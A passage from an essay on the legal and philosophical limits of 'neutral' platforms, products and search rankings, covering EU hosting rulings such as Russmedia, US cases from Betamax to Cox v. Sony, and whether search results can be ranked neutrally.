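Gillespie's argument does little to weaken a company's position under Section 230, because that protection doesn't depend on whether the company was passive. Under European Union law, it does. A 2000 directive protects a host, meaning a service that stores information for its users, if the host doesn't know about illegal material and removes it quickly once it does. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) explain in *When Hosting Becomes Doing* that whether a host qualifies depends on its neutrality. The EU's Court of Justice established this in *Google France* (2010), a dispute about advertisers who paid Google to show their links when people searched for somebody else's trademark. The court held that a host is protected only if its role is "merely technical, automatic and passive".

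Google did not take on an active role merely by charging for advertisements, but it might by helping to write them. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court held that eBay would lose its protection if it helped sellers improve how their offers looked or promoted those offers. The Court was more lenient in *Cyando* (2021), holding that YouTube could sort videos into categories, recommend them based on a user's preferences and try to filter out pirated ones, and still count as a host.

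The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, replaced these parts of the directive but largely kept the scheme. Its Article 7 tries to avoid the Prodigy problem by providing that a host doesn't lose protection "solely" because it diligently looks for illegal material. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs platform regulation research at a Stanford programme, doubts that this is enough. She points out in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (2026) that a claimant can always argue that the search wasn't diligent, or that it was only one of several reasons to remove the protection. Baneke and colleagues see a similar tension for the largest platforms, because the same law gives them duties that are hard to carry out passively.

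### Russmedia and the rulings of 2026

The *Russmedia* ruling of 2 December 2025 bypassed the hosting protection. In August 2018 somebody posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but copies remained on other websites. A Romanian court awarded her damages, but an appeal court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia merely a host.

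The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Russmedia could not defend itself as a host, because the woman's claim came under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), Russmedia was partly responsible for the use of her data because it influenced the publication for its own commercial purposes. It had organised and presented the advertisements, allowed people to post them anonymously, and reserved the right to copy, modify or pass them on without needing a "valid reason".

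A site like this must now identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before they appear. It must also check who is posting them, refuse those that lack the consent of the person described or another legal basis, and take measures against copying. Russmedia could still use the hosting protection against other claims, such as defamation.

The ruling gives people in this woman's position a safeguard that Zeran never had. Removing the advertisement within an hour didn't undo the harm, but a check before publication might have prevented it. But in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026), Keller argues that sites will delete lawful posts to be safe, and that identity checks could turn a site that carries sex workers' advertisements into a register of sex workers. Small companies may also be unable to afford the systems for screening uploads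 that their large rivals already have. Keller adds that most of what counted against Publi24, including its contract terms, is ordinary practice, and that YouTube kept its legal protection in *Cyando* while doing similar things.

The Court then narrowed the hosting protection itself. Coyote System, a French company with a driving app, objected to rules that stop it from passing on users' reports of certain police checks. According to the press release *Information society services* (2026), the Court held on 16 June 2026 that a service loses the protection if it uses an algorithm to decide whether, how and in what order to rebroadcast information, because it then controls that information. Read literally, this covers almost every social network, since even showing the newest posts first requires an algorithm that decides the order.

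Michael FitzGerald wrote in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (2026) that the ruling, on its face, eviscerates Europe's equivalent of Section 230. A later court might confine it to services like Coyote's, since turning drivers' reports into alerts is arguably a bigger step than putting a video in a list. A month later the Court issued a ruling that is easier to defend, because the company involved was hardly passive. The press release *Multimedia platforms* (2026) describes how Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. The Court held that Google could not claim a host's protection after examining the creator's content and agreeing to share advertising revenue with him.

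In September 2026, a Frankfurt court took a broad view of control, holding that Meta's advertising auction and its ranking of the feed gave it control over the content, so it was not a protected host. The operator of Finanzfluss, a German financial website, and its founder had sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram advertisements that used the site's logo without permission to promote investments (Reuters, *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook*, 2026). Meta faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each fake advertisement (Rijo, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, 2026).

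Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned in July in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* that the Court's approach could harm users' free expression. Johnson (2026) argues in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* that the Frankfurt decision sets an unrealistic standard, and that governments should pursue the fraudsters and keep basing liability on what the platform knew. The point about knowledge is strong, because a company can rank a billion posts without knowing what any of them means. It is strongest for posts that people put up for free, since a company that could be liable for any of them will be quick to delete. It is weaker for advertisements, because although Meta may not have known that these were fraudulent, it sold the space and used an auction to determine who would see them.

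## Selling a product with many uses: guns, video recorders, file sharing and spyware

Meta ran the auction that put fraudulent advertisements in front of its users. A hammer maker has no such role after a sale, and will probably never learn whether a customer used the hammer to drive a nail or break a shop window. It relies on the general-purpose defence, the argument that a product has many lawful uses and the builder does not choose among them, so a customer who picks an unlawful use is responsible for it.

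This excuse differs from a telephone company's because a hammer company has no service to cut off after the sale. But it chose to sell hammers, and it decided how to design and advertise them. Its defence therefore depends largely on what it did up to the sale.

American courts developed the defence mainly in copyright cases, because manufacturers are easier to find than people who copy films and music at home.

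### The video recorder

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They argued that owners broke copyright law by taping programmes, and that Sony was liable for selling them the recorders. The studios wanted damages and an order against further sales. They named only one owner as a defendant, a client of their own law firm, and asked for nothing from any owner.

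Both sides surveyed owners and found that most used the machine for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme to watch once at a later time. In Sony's survey, 96% of owners had recorded something they would otherwise have missed. Officials from the main professional sports leagues testified that they didn't mind people taping their games. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, called home taping "a real service to families".

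In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony, holding that a company that sells copying equipment is not liable for its customers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting, which means recording a program to watch later, qualified because many copyright owners did not object to it. The Court also held that time-shifting was fair use even when the owner did object. Fair use is copying that the law allows without the owner's permission. The Court did not say how much lawful use would count as "substantial".

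Sony also had no contact with its customers after the sale, so it could not have known which of them were breaking the law or done much to stop them. It still nearly lost. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted five to four for the studios, and that Justice O'Connor then changed sides.

### The case for a broad defence

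The Betamax rule is generous to builders, since a product need only be *capable* of substantial lawful use. The best argument for the rule is that a ruling against the video recorder would have affected people who were not in court. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television, but winning would have given them control over a machine that people also used to record the rest. The trial judge pointed out that the seller of a typewriter, a camera or a photocopier also contributes, technically, to whatever the buyer copies with it.

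It is also hard to know early on what a product will be good for. According to Ochoa, Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, but manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The studios later made a great deal of money from films on tape, a business their lawsuit might have stifled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, credits the ruling with also protecting the makers of personal computers, internet routers and the iPod. Nobody can be sure what would have happened to those products without the ruling, but a company deciding whether to make one would have had to worry about lawsuits.

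A broad defence can leave people harmed by a product's users with nobody worth suing. A film studio, for example, can't sensibly take ten million households to court. Most people would probably accept this in exchange for video recorders when the loss is some royalties. It is harder to justify when the loss is somebody's life, and the argument from innovation is weaker for a product, such as a pistol, whose uses have been well known for centuries.

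### Promoting the unlawful use

Napster, a service that let people copy music from one another's computers, kept a central index of the files, which helped copyright owners shut it down through the courts. Two other companies, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed file-sharing software that needed no central index. Like Sony, they could say they didn't know who was copying what. The software also had some lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's plays, although a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted.

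Lower courts accepted this defence, but the Supreme Court rejected it in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", whatever else the product can do. It did not decide whether the remaining 10% or so was "substantial".

The evidence of that object was unusually strong. According to the opinion, republished by the United Nations' intellectual property agency, WIPO, StreamCast drafted an advertisement calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster". Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would bring publicity. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Court counted these facts against them, but said neither the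 lack of a filter nor the advertising income would have been enough on its own.

The Court had already considered promotion important in 1911, when it held a film company liable for selling a short film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and advertising it for public showing without the copyright owner's permission. Justice Holmes contrasted the company with a seller of spirits who merely knows or supposes that the buyer will do something unlawful with them.

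Under the *Grokster* rule, a company's advertising can help make it liable, and advertising affects who uses the product. A company that seeks out Napster's former users will end up with more customers who want to copy music illegally than one that doesn't. Still, the objection that the rule mostly punishes indiscretion has some merit. Two companies could distribute identical software, and only the one whose executives wrote incriminating emails would be liable. Companies have surely learned to write more careful emails.

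### Knowing who is doing it

Cox, an American internet provider, had more specific information about infringement than Sony, which knew only that some people who bought its video recorders might be infringing copyright. In 2013 and 2014, Sony's music business and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying connections that people had apparently used to share music illegally. Cox's policy had up to thirteen steps, from polite warnings to disconnection. In those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

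In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox. Cox is a carrier, but the Court judged it by the rule for products. As Ochoa observes, the Court in effect took the Betamax rule and substituted "service" for "product". Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or "tailored" the service to it, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and failed to stop it.

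Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring how a service differs from a product. Sony could not take back a Betamax after learning how its owner used it, but Cox supplied its customers anew each month and could have refused, like the filling-station cashier.

Still, Cox knew much less than the cashier. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, pointed out that a notice identified a connection, not a person. The culprit in a family home might be a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, and some of Cox's connections served whole hospitals and military bases. Disconnecting everyone is a severe response to a few illegally copied songs. These are good reasons for excusing Cox, but the majority's rule doesn't depend on them. Read literally, it would protect a provider even if a subscriber had told it exactly which albums he planned to copy next.

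Sotomayor also complained that the ruling makes pointless a 1998 law that shields internet providers from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Providers now have little need for that protection, and so less reason to have the policy. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, two other law professors, Cotropia and Gibson (2026), write that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", though they warn critics against focusing only on such faults.

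A supplier's knowledge of wrongdoing matters more in other areas of law. In a 1982 trademark case over falsely labelled pills, the Supreme Court stated that a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a customer that it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa notes that this is almost the same standard that the Court has now rejected for copyright. The law therefore has no general answer to whether a supplier may keep serving a known wrongdoer, and the answer may depend on whether the customer is infringing a copyright or a trademark.

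### Gun makers

Gun makers have a stronger defence than Sony's because Congress gave them one by statute, in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The law followed a wave of lawsuits that tried to make gun companies pay for harm done by people who misused their guns, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (2025). The Act bars most such suits from the start, so a gun maker usually doesn't have to argue about how many lawful uses its product has.

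The Act has exceptions. One allows a suit if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation was a close enough cause of the harm. Another covers design defects, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, this exception treats that act as the only cause of the injury. A missing safety catch may therefore support a lawsuit after an accident but not after a murder. Congress can decide who pays, but the design is equally defective in both cases.

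Mexico tried to use the exception for companies that break the law. It sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to people who supplied the drug cartels. Mexico said the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, and made some models with features that appealed to cartel members.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Kagan's opinion assumed Mexico's allegations were true, but found that they didn't amount to aiding and abetting, which requires more than indifference to a crime. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and many law-abiding Americans also bought the models that cartel members liked.

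The manufacturers' lawyer, Noel Francisco, told the ABA Journal that the company makes a legal product that millions of Americans buy and is "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product", which is a fairly pure version of the neutral tool claim. His statement is now mostly accurate as a description of American law. That doesn't mean the companies couldn't have foreseen the smuggling, or that they had no cheap way to reduce it. The ruling also left them open to some suits, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* indicates. A claimant would have a better case than Mexico's if it could trace guns through a particular dealer and show that the manufacturer had knowingly helped that dealer break the law.

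### Roommates.com and the neutral tools test

Websites can make a version of the general-purpose defence under Section 230, which doesn't cover content they helped to develop. The leading case on the neutral tools test concerned a website that matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one.

Roommates.com made every subscriber answer questions about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and choose their preferences on the same points from menus. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to decide which listings a person could see. It also gave subscribers a blank box for other comments. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that all of this broke housing discrimination laws.

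Judge Alex Kozinski (2008), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, wrote for the majority of a federal appeals court that a website loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The majority then went through the site piece by piece:

- *The questions.* Roommates.com had written them itself, so it had no protection for asking them.
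- *The profile answers.* Subscribers chose them, but only from the site's list, and they couldn't use the service without choosing. The site had therefore helped to develop the answers and had no protection for them either.
- *The search and email systems.* These hid listings from people according to the same answers. A gay man, for example, would not hear about a room whose owner had ruled out gay men. Again, the site had no protection.
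- *The comment box.* The site only invited people to describe themselves and what they were looking for. It was protected whatever they wrote.

Subscribers often wrote things much worse than anything on the menus. One was "NOT looking for black muslims". But the test is who contributed to the unlawful part, however offensive it is. The site had done nothing to prompt that remark, but it had required everybody to say whether they would live with children.

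Kozinski also described a search engine as a neutral tool when somebody types in "white roommate". In another of his examples, an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting.

Three judges dissented in part. Judge McKeown wrote that sorting and searching other people's information is what interactive websites do, and that the ruling would leave them unsure where their protection ended. Her worry had some basis. The majority said a dating site could use much the same menus and keep its protection, because the menus would not contribute to anything unlawful there. So whether a menu is a "neutral tool" depends partly on what the law forbids in that line of business.

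Roommates.com lost the argument about neutrality but still won the case. Harvard Law School's *Ninth Circuit holds that the Fair Housing Act does not regulate roommate choices or advertisements* recounts that in 2012 the same court ruled that the Act doesn't cover how people choose whom to live with, so the company hadn't broken the law.

The same appeals court extended the reasoning to advertising in *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023). Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, was looking for a home in New York. She alleged that when she and a white friend ran the same Facebook search side by side, the friend saw more advertisements for homes in the places Vargas wanted. Facebook's menus let advertisers exclude groups from their audience.

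Facebook replied that its tools were neutral because it offered them to all advertisers, many of whom could use them lawfully. A shop selling maternity clothes, for example, may reasonably want to reach only women. The court accepted that this made Facebook somewhat different from Roommates.com, but still denied it protection at that stage because Facebook had created the categories, decided which users belonged in them and, according to the complaint, promoted its tools to housing advertisers in particular. The court let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether anyone had discriminated against Vargas.

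### Spyware that its maker helps to run

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that can secretly read the data on a person's phone and switch on its camera and microphone. NSO has long said that it sells Pegasus only to government agencies, for fighting crime and terrorism, and that these agencies choose the targets and are responsible for how they use it. In 2019 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO over an attack on about 1,400 WhatsApp users.

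According to SecurityWeek, a judge ruled in December 2024 that NSO was liable for the hacking, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, roughly nine times the compensation. Arab News' *US court bars Israel's NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025) reported that she found NSO's behaviour fell short of the "particularly egregious" standard required for the larger sum. The reduction did not shift any responsibility to NSO's customers.

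NSO's attempt to blame its customers failed because it had done so much of the work itself. Evidence at the trial showed that NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code to find a way to install Pegasus unnoticed. WhatsApp argued in court filings that a customer only had to enter a phone number, and that NSO's system did the rest. If so, NSO was closer to hacking phones on its customers' behalf than to selling them a tool. Some of the targets may well have been terrorists, but that would at most excuse the customers for wanting access to their phones, not NSO for the hacking that WhatsApp sued over.

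Cox and NSO both kept serving their customers after the sale, so a continuing service doesn't automatically defeat the defence. But Cox gave customers who pirated music the same internet connection as its other customers, while NSO supplied the means to get into each phone.

Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. She found evidence that its spyware could still get into users' devices, according to Courthouse News' *Israeli spyware company blocked from WhatsApp* (2025). NSO had argued that such an order could "force it out of business", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its customers, not NSO, did the targeting.

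## Ranking by an automatic rule: why search engines could not be neutral

NSO could say that its customers chose the phone numbers, but people who use a search engine choose only the words they type. The search company decides which of many thousands of pages they see first. To deny responsibility for that order, it has to attribute it to a formula. It then claims procedural neutrality, meaning that it ranks every page by the same rule and that only relevance counts. *Algorithmic neutrality*, by the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023), similarly defines a neutral search engine as one whose rankings depend on no value except relevance.

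By that definition, automating a ranking is not enough to make it neutral, because a company can write its own interests into the formula. American Airlines did this long before the web existed.

### American Airlines' booking system

From 1976, American Airlines put terminals for its booking system, SABRE, into travel agents' offices. An agent typed in a route and a date and got a list of flights, including those of other airlines. Agents were busy and rarely looked far down the list. According to a figure cited in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, agents made 90% of bookings from the first screen.

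SABRE's program moved American's flights up the list. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated U.S. airlines, banned the practice by requiring booking systems to order flights by criteria that applied equally to every airline and did not depend on an airline's identity.

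American's computer picked the flights each traveller saw by applying the same fixed rule every time, with no employee choosing them. The display was still biased, because the rule was written partly to serve American's interest.

Even a rule that ignores the airline's name can leave some airlines worse off. Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss a reservation system that ranked journeys on a single airline higher, a reasonable preference since most passengers would rather not change airlines halfway. But foreign airlines weren't allowed to fly between American cities, so a British airline needed an American partner for the first leg of a trip from Phoenix to London by way of New York, and its flights appeared further down the list. The procedure was neutral but its effect was unequal, as it was when the chair gave both sides of the bypass debate five minutes.

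### "Automatic" in public, "opinion" in court

In 2004 the first result on Google for the word "Jew" was Jew Watch, an antisemitic website. When people petitioned Google to remove it, a spokesman, David Krane, said that the company found the result offensive but that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes" (*New York Times*, quoted in Battelle, 2004, *The Politics of SERPs*). A Google representative quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) went further, saying that computer algorithms alone determined the results and that "we're not able to make any manual changes".

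Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave Congress a similar account in December 2018, when a congresswoman asked why a search for "idiot" brought up Donald Trump. According to Fortune (2018), he replied that Google matches the word against billions of stored pages and ranks them by more than 200 signals, such as relevance, freshness and popularity. "We build our products in a neutral way," he said at the same hearing, according to The Express Tribune's *Google CEO spars with lawmakers on bias, privacy* (2018).

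Google had described its rankings very differently when Search King, an Oklahoma company, sued over them. Search King sold advertising space and links on websites that Google ranked highly. Google counts a link from an important site in a page's favor, so Search King's customers were in effect paying to improve their rankings. In 2002 Google cut the company's PageRank, a score from 0 to 10 for a page's importance, from 8 to 4. Search King's visitors dwindled, and it asked a federal court to make Google restore the score.

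According to the lawyer Martin Samson's account of *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc.*, Google conceded that it had deliberately lowered Search King's PageRank below what its usual algorithms would have given. Google argued that a PageRank is an opinion. The court agreed in January 2003, calling such a score "inherently subjective in nature" and holding that the First Amendment protected it. It dismissed the case that May.

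Google's rankings were called subjective in an Oklahoma court in 2003 and objective in the *New York Times* a year later. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem because, as Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) pointed out, one can reach an opinion by an objective procedure. Suppose a school ranks its applicants by adding up their exam marks, with mathematics counting double. Anybody who does the sum will get the same list, but counting mathematics double reflects the school's opinion about what matters. Volokh and Falk's *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012), which Google commissioned, describes Google's rankings in the same way. It compares the company to a newspaper editor and says that Google's algorithms contain its engineers' judgments about what users will find useful.

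Google used the word "automatic" to claim that it couldn't change results by hand. That is hard to believe of a company that had just defended its right to lower Search King's score. Google also removed Jew Watch from its German results for legal reasons. It could have done the same in America, but its policy was not to. The policy may have been a good one, since a company that removes one hateful site on request will soon have thousands of requests to judge. But it was a choice that Google needed to defend, like Cloudflare's decision to keep serving a notorious website.

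The opinion defence also undermines the excuse that the computer did it. If the school's formula turned away nearly every child from one village, the head could hardly blame arithmetic. James Grimmelmann (2009), in *The Google Dilemma*, makes this point about Jew Watch. Google's programmers never told a computer to rank that site first, but they did choose the criteria that put it there, and could have chosen others. A ranking that is Google's own opinion for the purposes of free speech is Google's own for the purposes of blame as well. (Ranking a site first is not the same as agreeing with it, of course, any more than a librarian who fetches *Mein Kampf* is a Nazi.)

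Grimmelmann thinks Search King deserved to lose, because results would fill up with junk if search companies couldn't demote sites that trade in links. But he worries that the court's reasoning, taken literally, would protect a search company that demoted a site out of malice.

Volokh and Falk also argue that Google never promised users neutral results, so nobody can complain that they were misled. That was a generous reading even in 2012, since Google's website had once told users that no human was involved in the results. The argument is harder to defend after Pichai's testimony.

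### Why relevance cannot settle the order

Suppose Google had never touched a result by hand and had no interest in who came first. Phillips-Brown argues that its rankings still couldn't have been neutral, and neither could anybody else's. The argument has five steps:

1. A neutral search engine ranks pages by relevance and nothing else.
2. Relevance has several dimensions. A page about hurricanes may be relevant because it is closely about the subject, because it covers a hurricane that everyone has heard of, or because it contains a lot of information.
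3. One page can do better on one dimension and worse on another. To say which is more relevant overall, one has to decide how much each dimension counts.
4. Nothing in the idea of relevance makes one set of weights the right one.
5. So some other value has to choose the weights, and it then helps to decide the order.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose a search engine gives each page two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely it fits the topic and one for how popular it is. Page A is a thorough article that few people read. Page B is less thorough, but many sites link to it. Page C scores low on both.

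| Page | Topic | Popularity | Total if topic counts 0.7 and popularity 0.3 | Total if topic counts 0.4 and popularity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Page A comes first with the first set of weights, where its total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and page B comes first with the second. The order switches when the weight on topic falls below about 0.56. The pages are the same in both cases, and the computer applies its rule to both impartially each time.

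Equal weights would not make the ranking neutral, because somebody must first decide what to count as a dimension. With two equal weights, B ranks first, by 0.65 to 0.60. Suppose an engineer then splits the topic score in two, one for being on the subject and one for detail, and A gets 0.9 on both while B gets 0.5 on both. With three equal weights, A ranks first, by 0.70 to 0.60.

Choosing at random has the same problem. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that will interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. If it draws one of the six names from a hat, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first tosses a coin to choose the party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican has a one-in-eight chance.

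The fourth step is the most open to challenge. Some philosophers hold that things with several dimensions can always be compared. If they are right, there is a correct set of weights, and a company that uses the wrong set has made a mistake about relevance but has not necessarily introduced another value. Neutrality would then be possible, but this would be little use to Google in an argument with a website that came second, because Google would have to show that it had found the correct weights.

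A more practical objection is that the weights can come from the searcher's purpose, without any outside values. Phillips-Brown borrows an old story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton said "that's where the money is". The priest wanted to know why he stole at all, but Sutton explained why he stole from banks. Two people could type the same question into a search engine, one wanting to know why Sutton stole and the other why he chose banks, and different pages would be relevant to each.

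Phillips-Brown accepts that this is true of some searches, but not all. A child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no particular facts in mind, so her purpose doesn't determine whether a famous storm matters more than a good diagram. This seems right, and a search company also has to serve many people who type the same word. If six in ten of them want tonight's forecast and the rest are doing homework, their purposes conflict, and putting the forecast first favours the majority. That is probably sensible, but relevance alone doesn't require it.

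### What bias can still mean

If every ranking depends on some outside value, it can seem pointless to complain that one is biased. Tarleton Gillespie came close to saying this in 2014, when he wrote that disputes about search bias have no firm basis because there is no unbiased measure of relevance.

Page C in the example shows why this goes too far. It is worse than A and B on both dimensions, so it comes last under any weights. If C belongs to the search company and appears at the top anyway, the company's interest has overridden relevance. Phillips-Brown calls this overriding bias, and any company can avoid it. Choosing between A and B is different because relevance alone doesn't settle their order, so some outside value has to supplement it. A's owner can't reasonably complain that the company used an outside value, but can complain about which one it used, for example if the company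 chose its weights because B carries its advertisements.

Search engines are sometimes right to override relevance. Images of child abuse are relevant to someone who searches for them, but a search engine should refuse to show them.

Phillips-Brown also allows for a limited, "local" neutrality, which excludes values of one kind. Google can keep its staff's politics out of its formula, and this may well be all that Pichai meant when he said in his written testimony (2018) that he leads the company "without political bias". But if Google gives popularity a heavy weight, pages about a small party that already struggles to get noticed will rank lower, and even fewer people will notice it. Although nobody meant to harm the party, it can fairly object that other weights were just as defensible and would have hurt it less. To answer that objection, Google would have to show how its weights affect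 small parties, which it can't do by pointing to its good intentions.

The impossibility argument therefore refutes the claim that only relevance decides the order of results, but it doesn't apply to the narrower claim that a company treats its own pages like everybody else's, which regulators can check.

### Foundem and the Google Shopping case

Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem dropped from the top three results to somewhere between 70th and 79th place. It stayed near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, which Phillips-Brown takes as a sign that the site had not got worse. The Raffs campaigned for "search neutrality", a legal duty for search companies to treat websites even-handedly, and complained to the European Commission.

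In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), Grimmelmann identified eight meanings that supporters had given the phrase and argued that none would make a sensible regulation. If neutrality means treating all websites equally, it defeats the purpose of a search engine, which is to distinguish between them. If it means maximising relevance, regulators can't measure it. Requiring Google to publish its whole formula would help spammers. Another of the eight, as listed on the technology blog The Technium, would confine search companies to general rules and stop them from promoting or demoting individual sites. Under that restriction, Google could have done little about a link seller like Search King until it found a general rule that covered it.

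Foundem ranked better elsewhere, but Grimmelmann asked who was to say that Yahoo was right and Google wrong. The law professor Eric Goldman (2011), in *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”*, includes this among his favourite lines from the essay. The question is fair if Foundem's complaint was that Google had underrated it, because Yahoo's ranking also depended on a set of weights.

The Commission got around this difficulty by comparing how Google treated its own price comparison service with how it treated rival ones. Google showed its own service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page. Rivals appeared as ordinary links, and Google's algorithms tended to rank them lower because of features that such sites share. Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. The Commission found that even the best-placed rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results,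 while the first page got about 95% of all clicks. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion.

Google lost both of its appeals. The Court of Justice gave the final judgment on 10 September 2024, according to the press release *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). The legal site Mondaq reports that the Court said a company that favours its own products is not competing unfairly as a general rule, but that Google's conduct in this case was discriminatory. Google told Euronews (2024) that the judgment "relates to a very specific set of facts" and that it had changed its practice in 2017.

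The case is good evidence of overriding bias. The regulator could prove the bias by showing that Google had one rule for its rivals and another for itself, so it didn't need a theory of perfect relevance. Grimmelmann could accept much of this, since he had named competition law as one of the proper ways to deal with search companies. *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (The Laboratorium, 2014) summarises his later view that mere disagreement about results is no basis for regulation, but that the law may stop a search company from being dishonest with its users. That test would catch a company that buries a rival's page while privately thinking it is the best answer.

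Article 6(5) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act has since made the principle a standing rule for the largest companies, forbidding them to rank their own services more favourably than similar ones from other firms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search breaks this rule with its shopping, flight, train and hotel services, among others. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the decision covers nine services and carries a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company. The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the answers that Google generates above its links.

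### How much the order matters

A biased ranking matters more if people read only the first few results, and the Commission's figures on clicks suggest that they mostly do. But those figures only measure clicks. It is harder to find out whether rankings change who succeeds on the web or what people believe.

Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines favoured the sites of the rich and powerful. No search engine then covered more than about a sixth of the web, and pages with many links pointing to them were more likely to be included at all. Popular sites would get more visitors, then more links, and so rise further. This is a persuasive account of how an automatic rule could entrench sites that were already popular, but Introna and Nissenbaum inferred it from how search engines worked and did not measure where people went. When Santo Fortunato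 and three colleagues looked at traffic in 2006, they found that popular sites got far less than this feedback would have given them. People search for many obscure things, and famous sites don't help with most of these.

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson directly tested how the order of search results affects opinions, in five experiments with 4,556 people, published in 2015. In the first three, Americans in San Diego read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom they knew little about, and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that gave every group the same 30 results, linked to real web pages, in a different order. One group saw pages favourable to Julia Gillard first, another saw pages favourable to Tony Abbott first, and a third saw a mixture. Afterwards they said again how they would vote.

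The number of people who supported the favoured candidate rose by between 37% and 63% in these experiments, and by about 37% in a larger one with 2,100 people across the United States. These are relative increases, so if 50 people in a hundred backed a candidate beforehand, a 37% rise would take the number to about 69. That is still a large effect for a change in the order of some links. In several of the experiments, few people noticed any bias when Epstein and Robertson placed a page favouring the other candidate among the top results.

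The fifth experiment is the most informative about real elections. It used 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 campaign and asked about the candidates actually standing. The increase was only about 10%, presumably because these people already knew something about the candidates. The effect may be even smaller in ordinary life, where people also hear from friends, newspapers, television and the other side's supporters. The participants answered just after reading, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

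The experiments also do not show that Google has ever done this. Amit Singhal, then the head of Google's search division, replied that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate how people felt about any subject. He may be right, but his reply is about Google's intentions, while the experiments concern how rankings affect people whatever the company intends.

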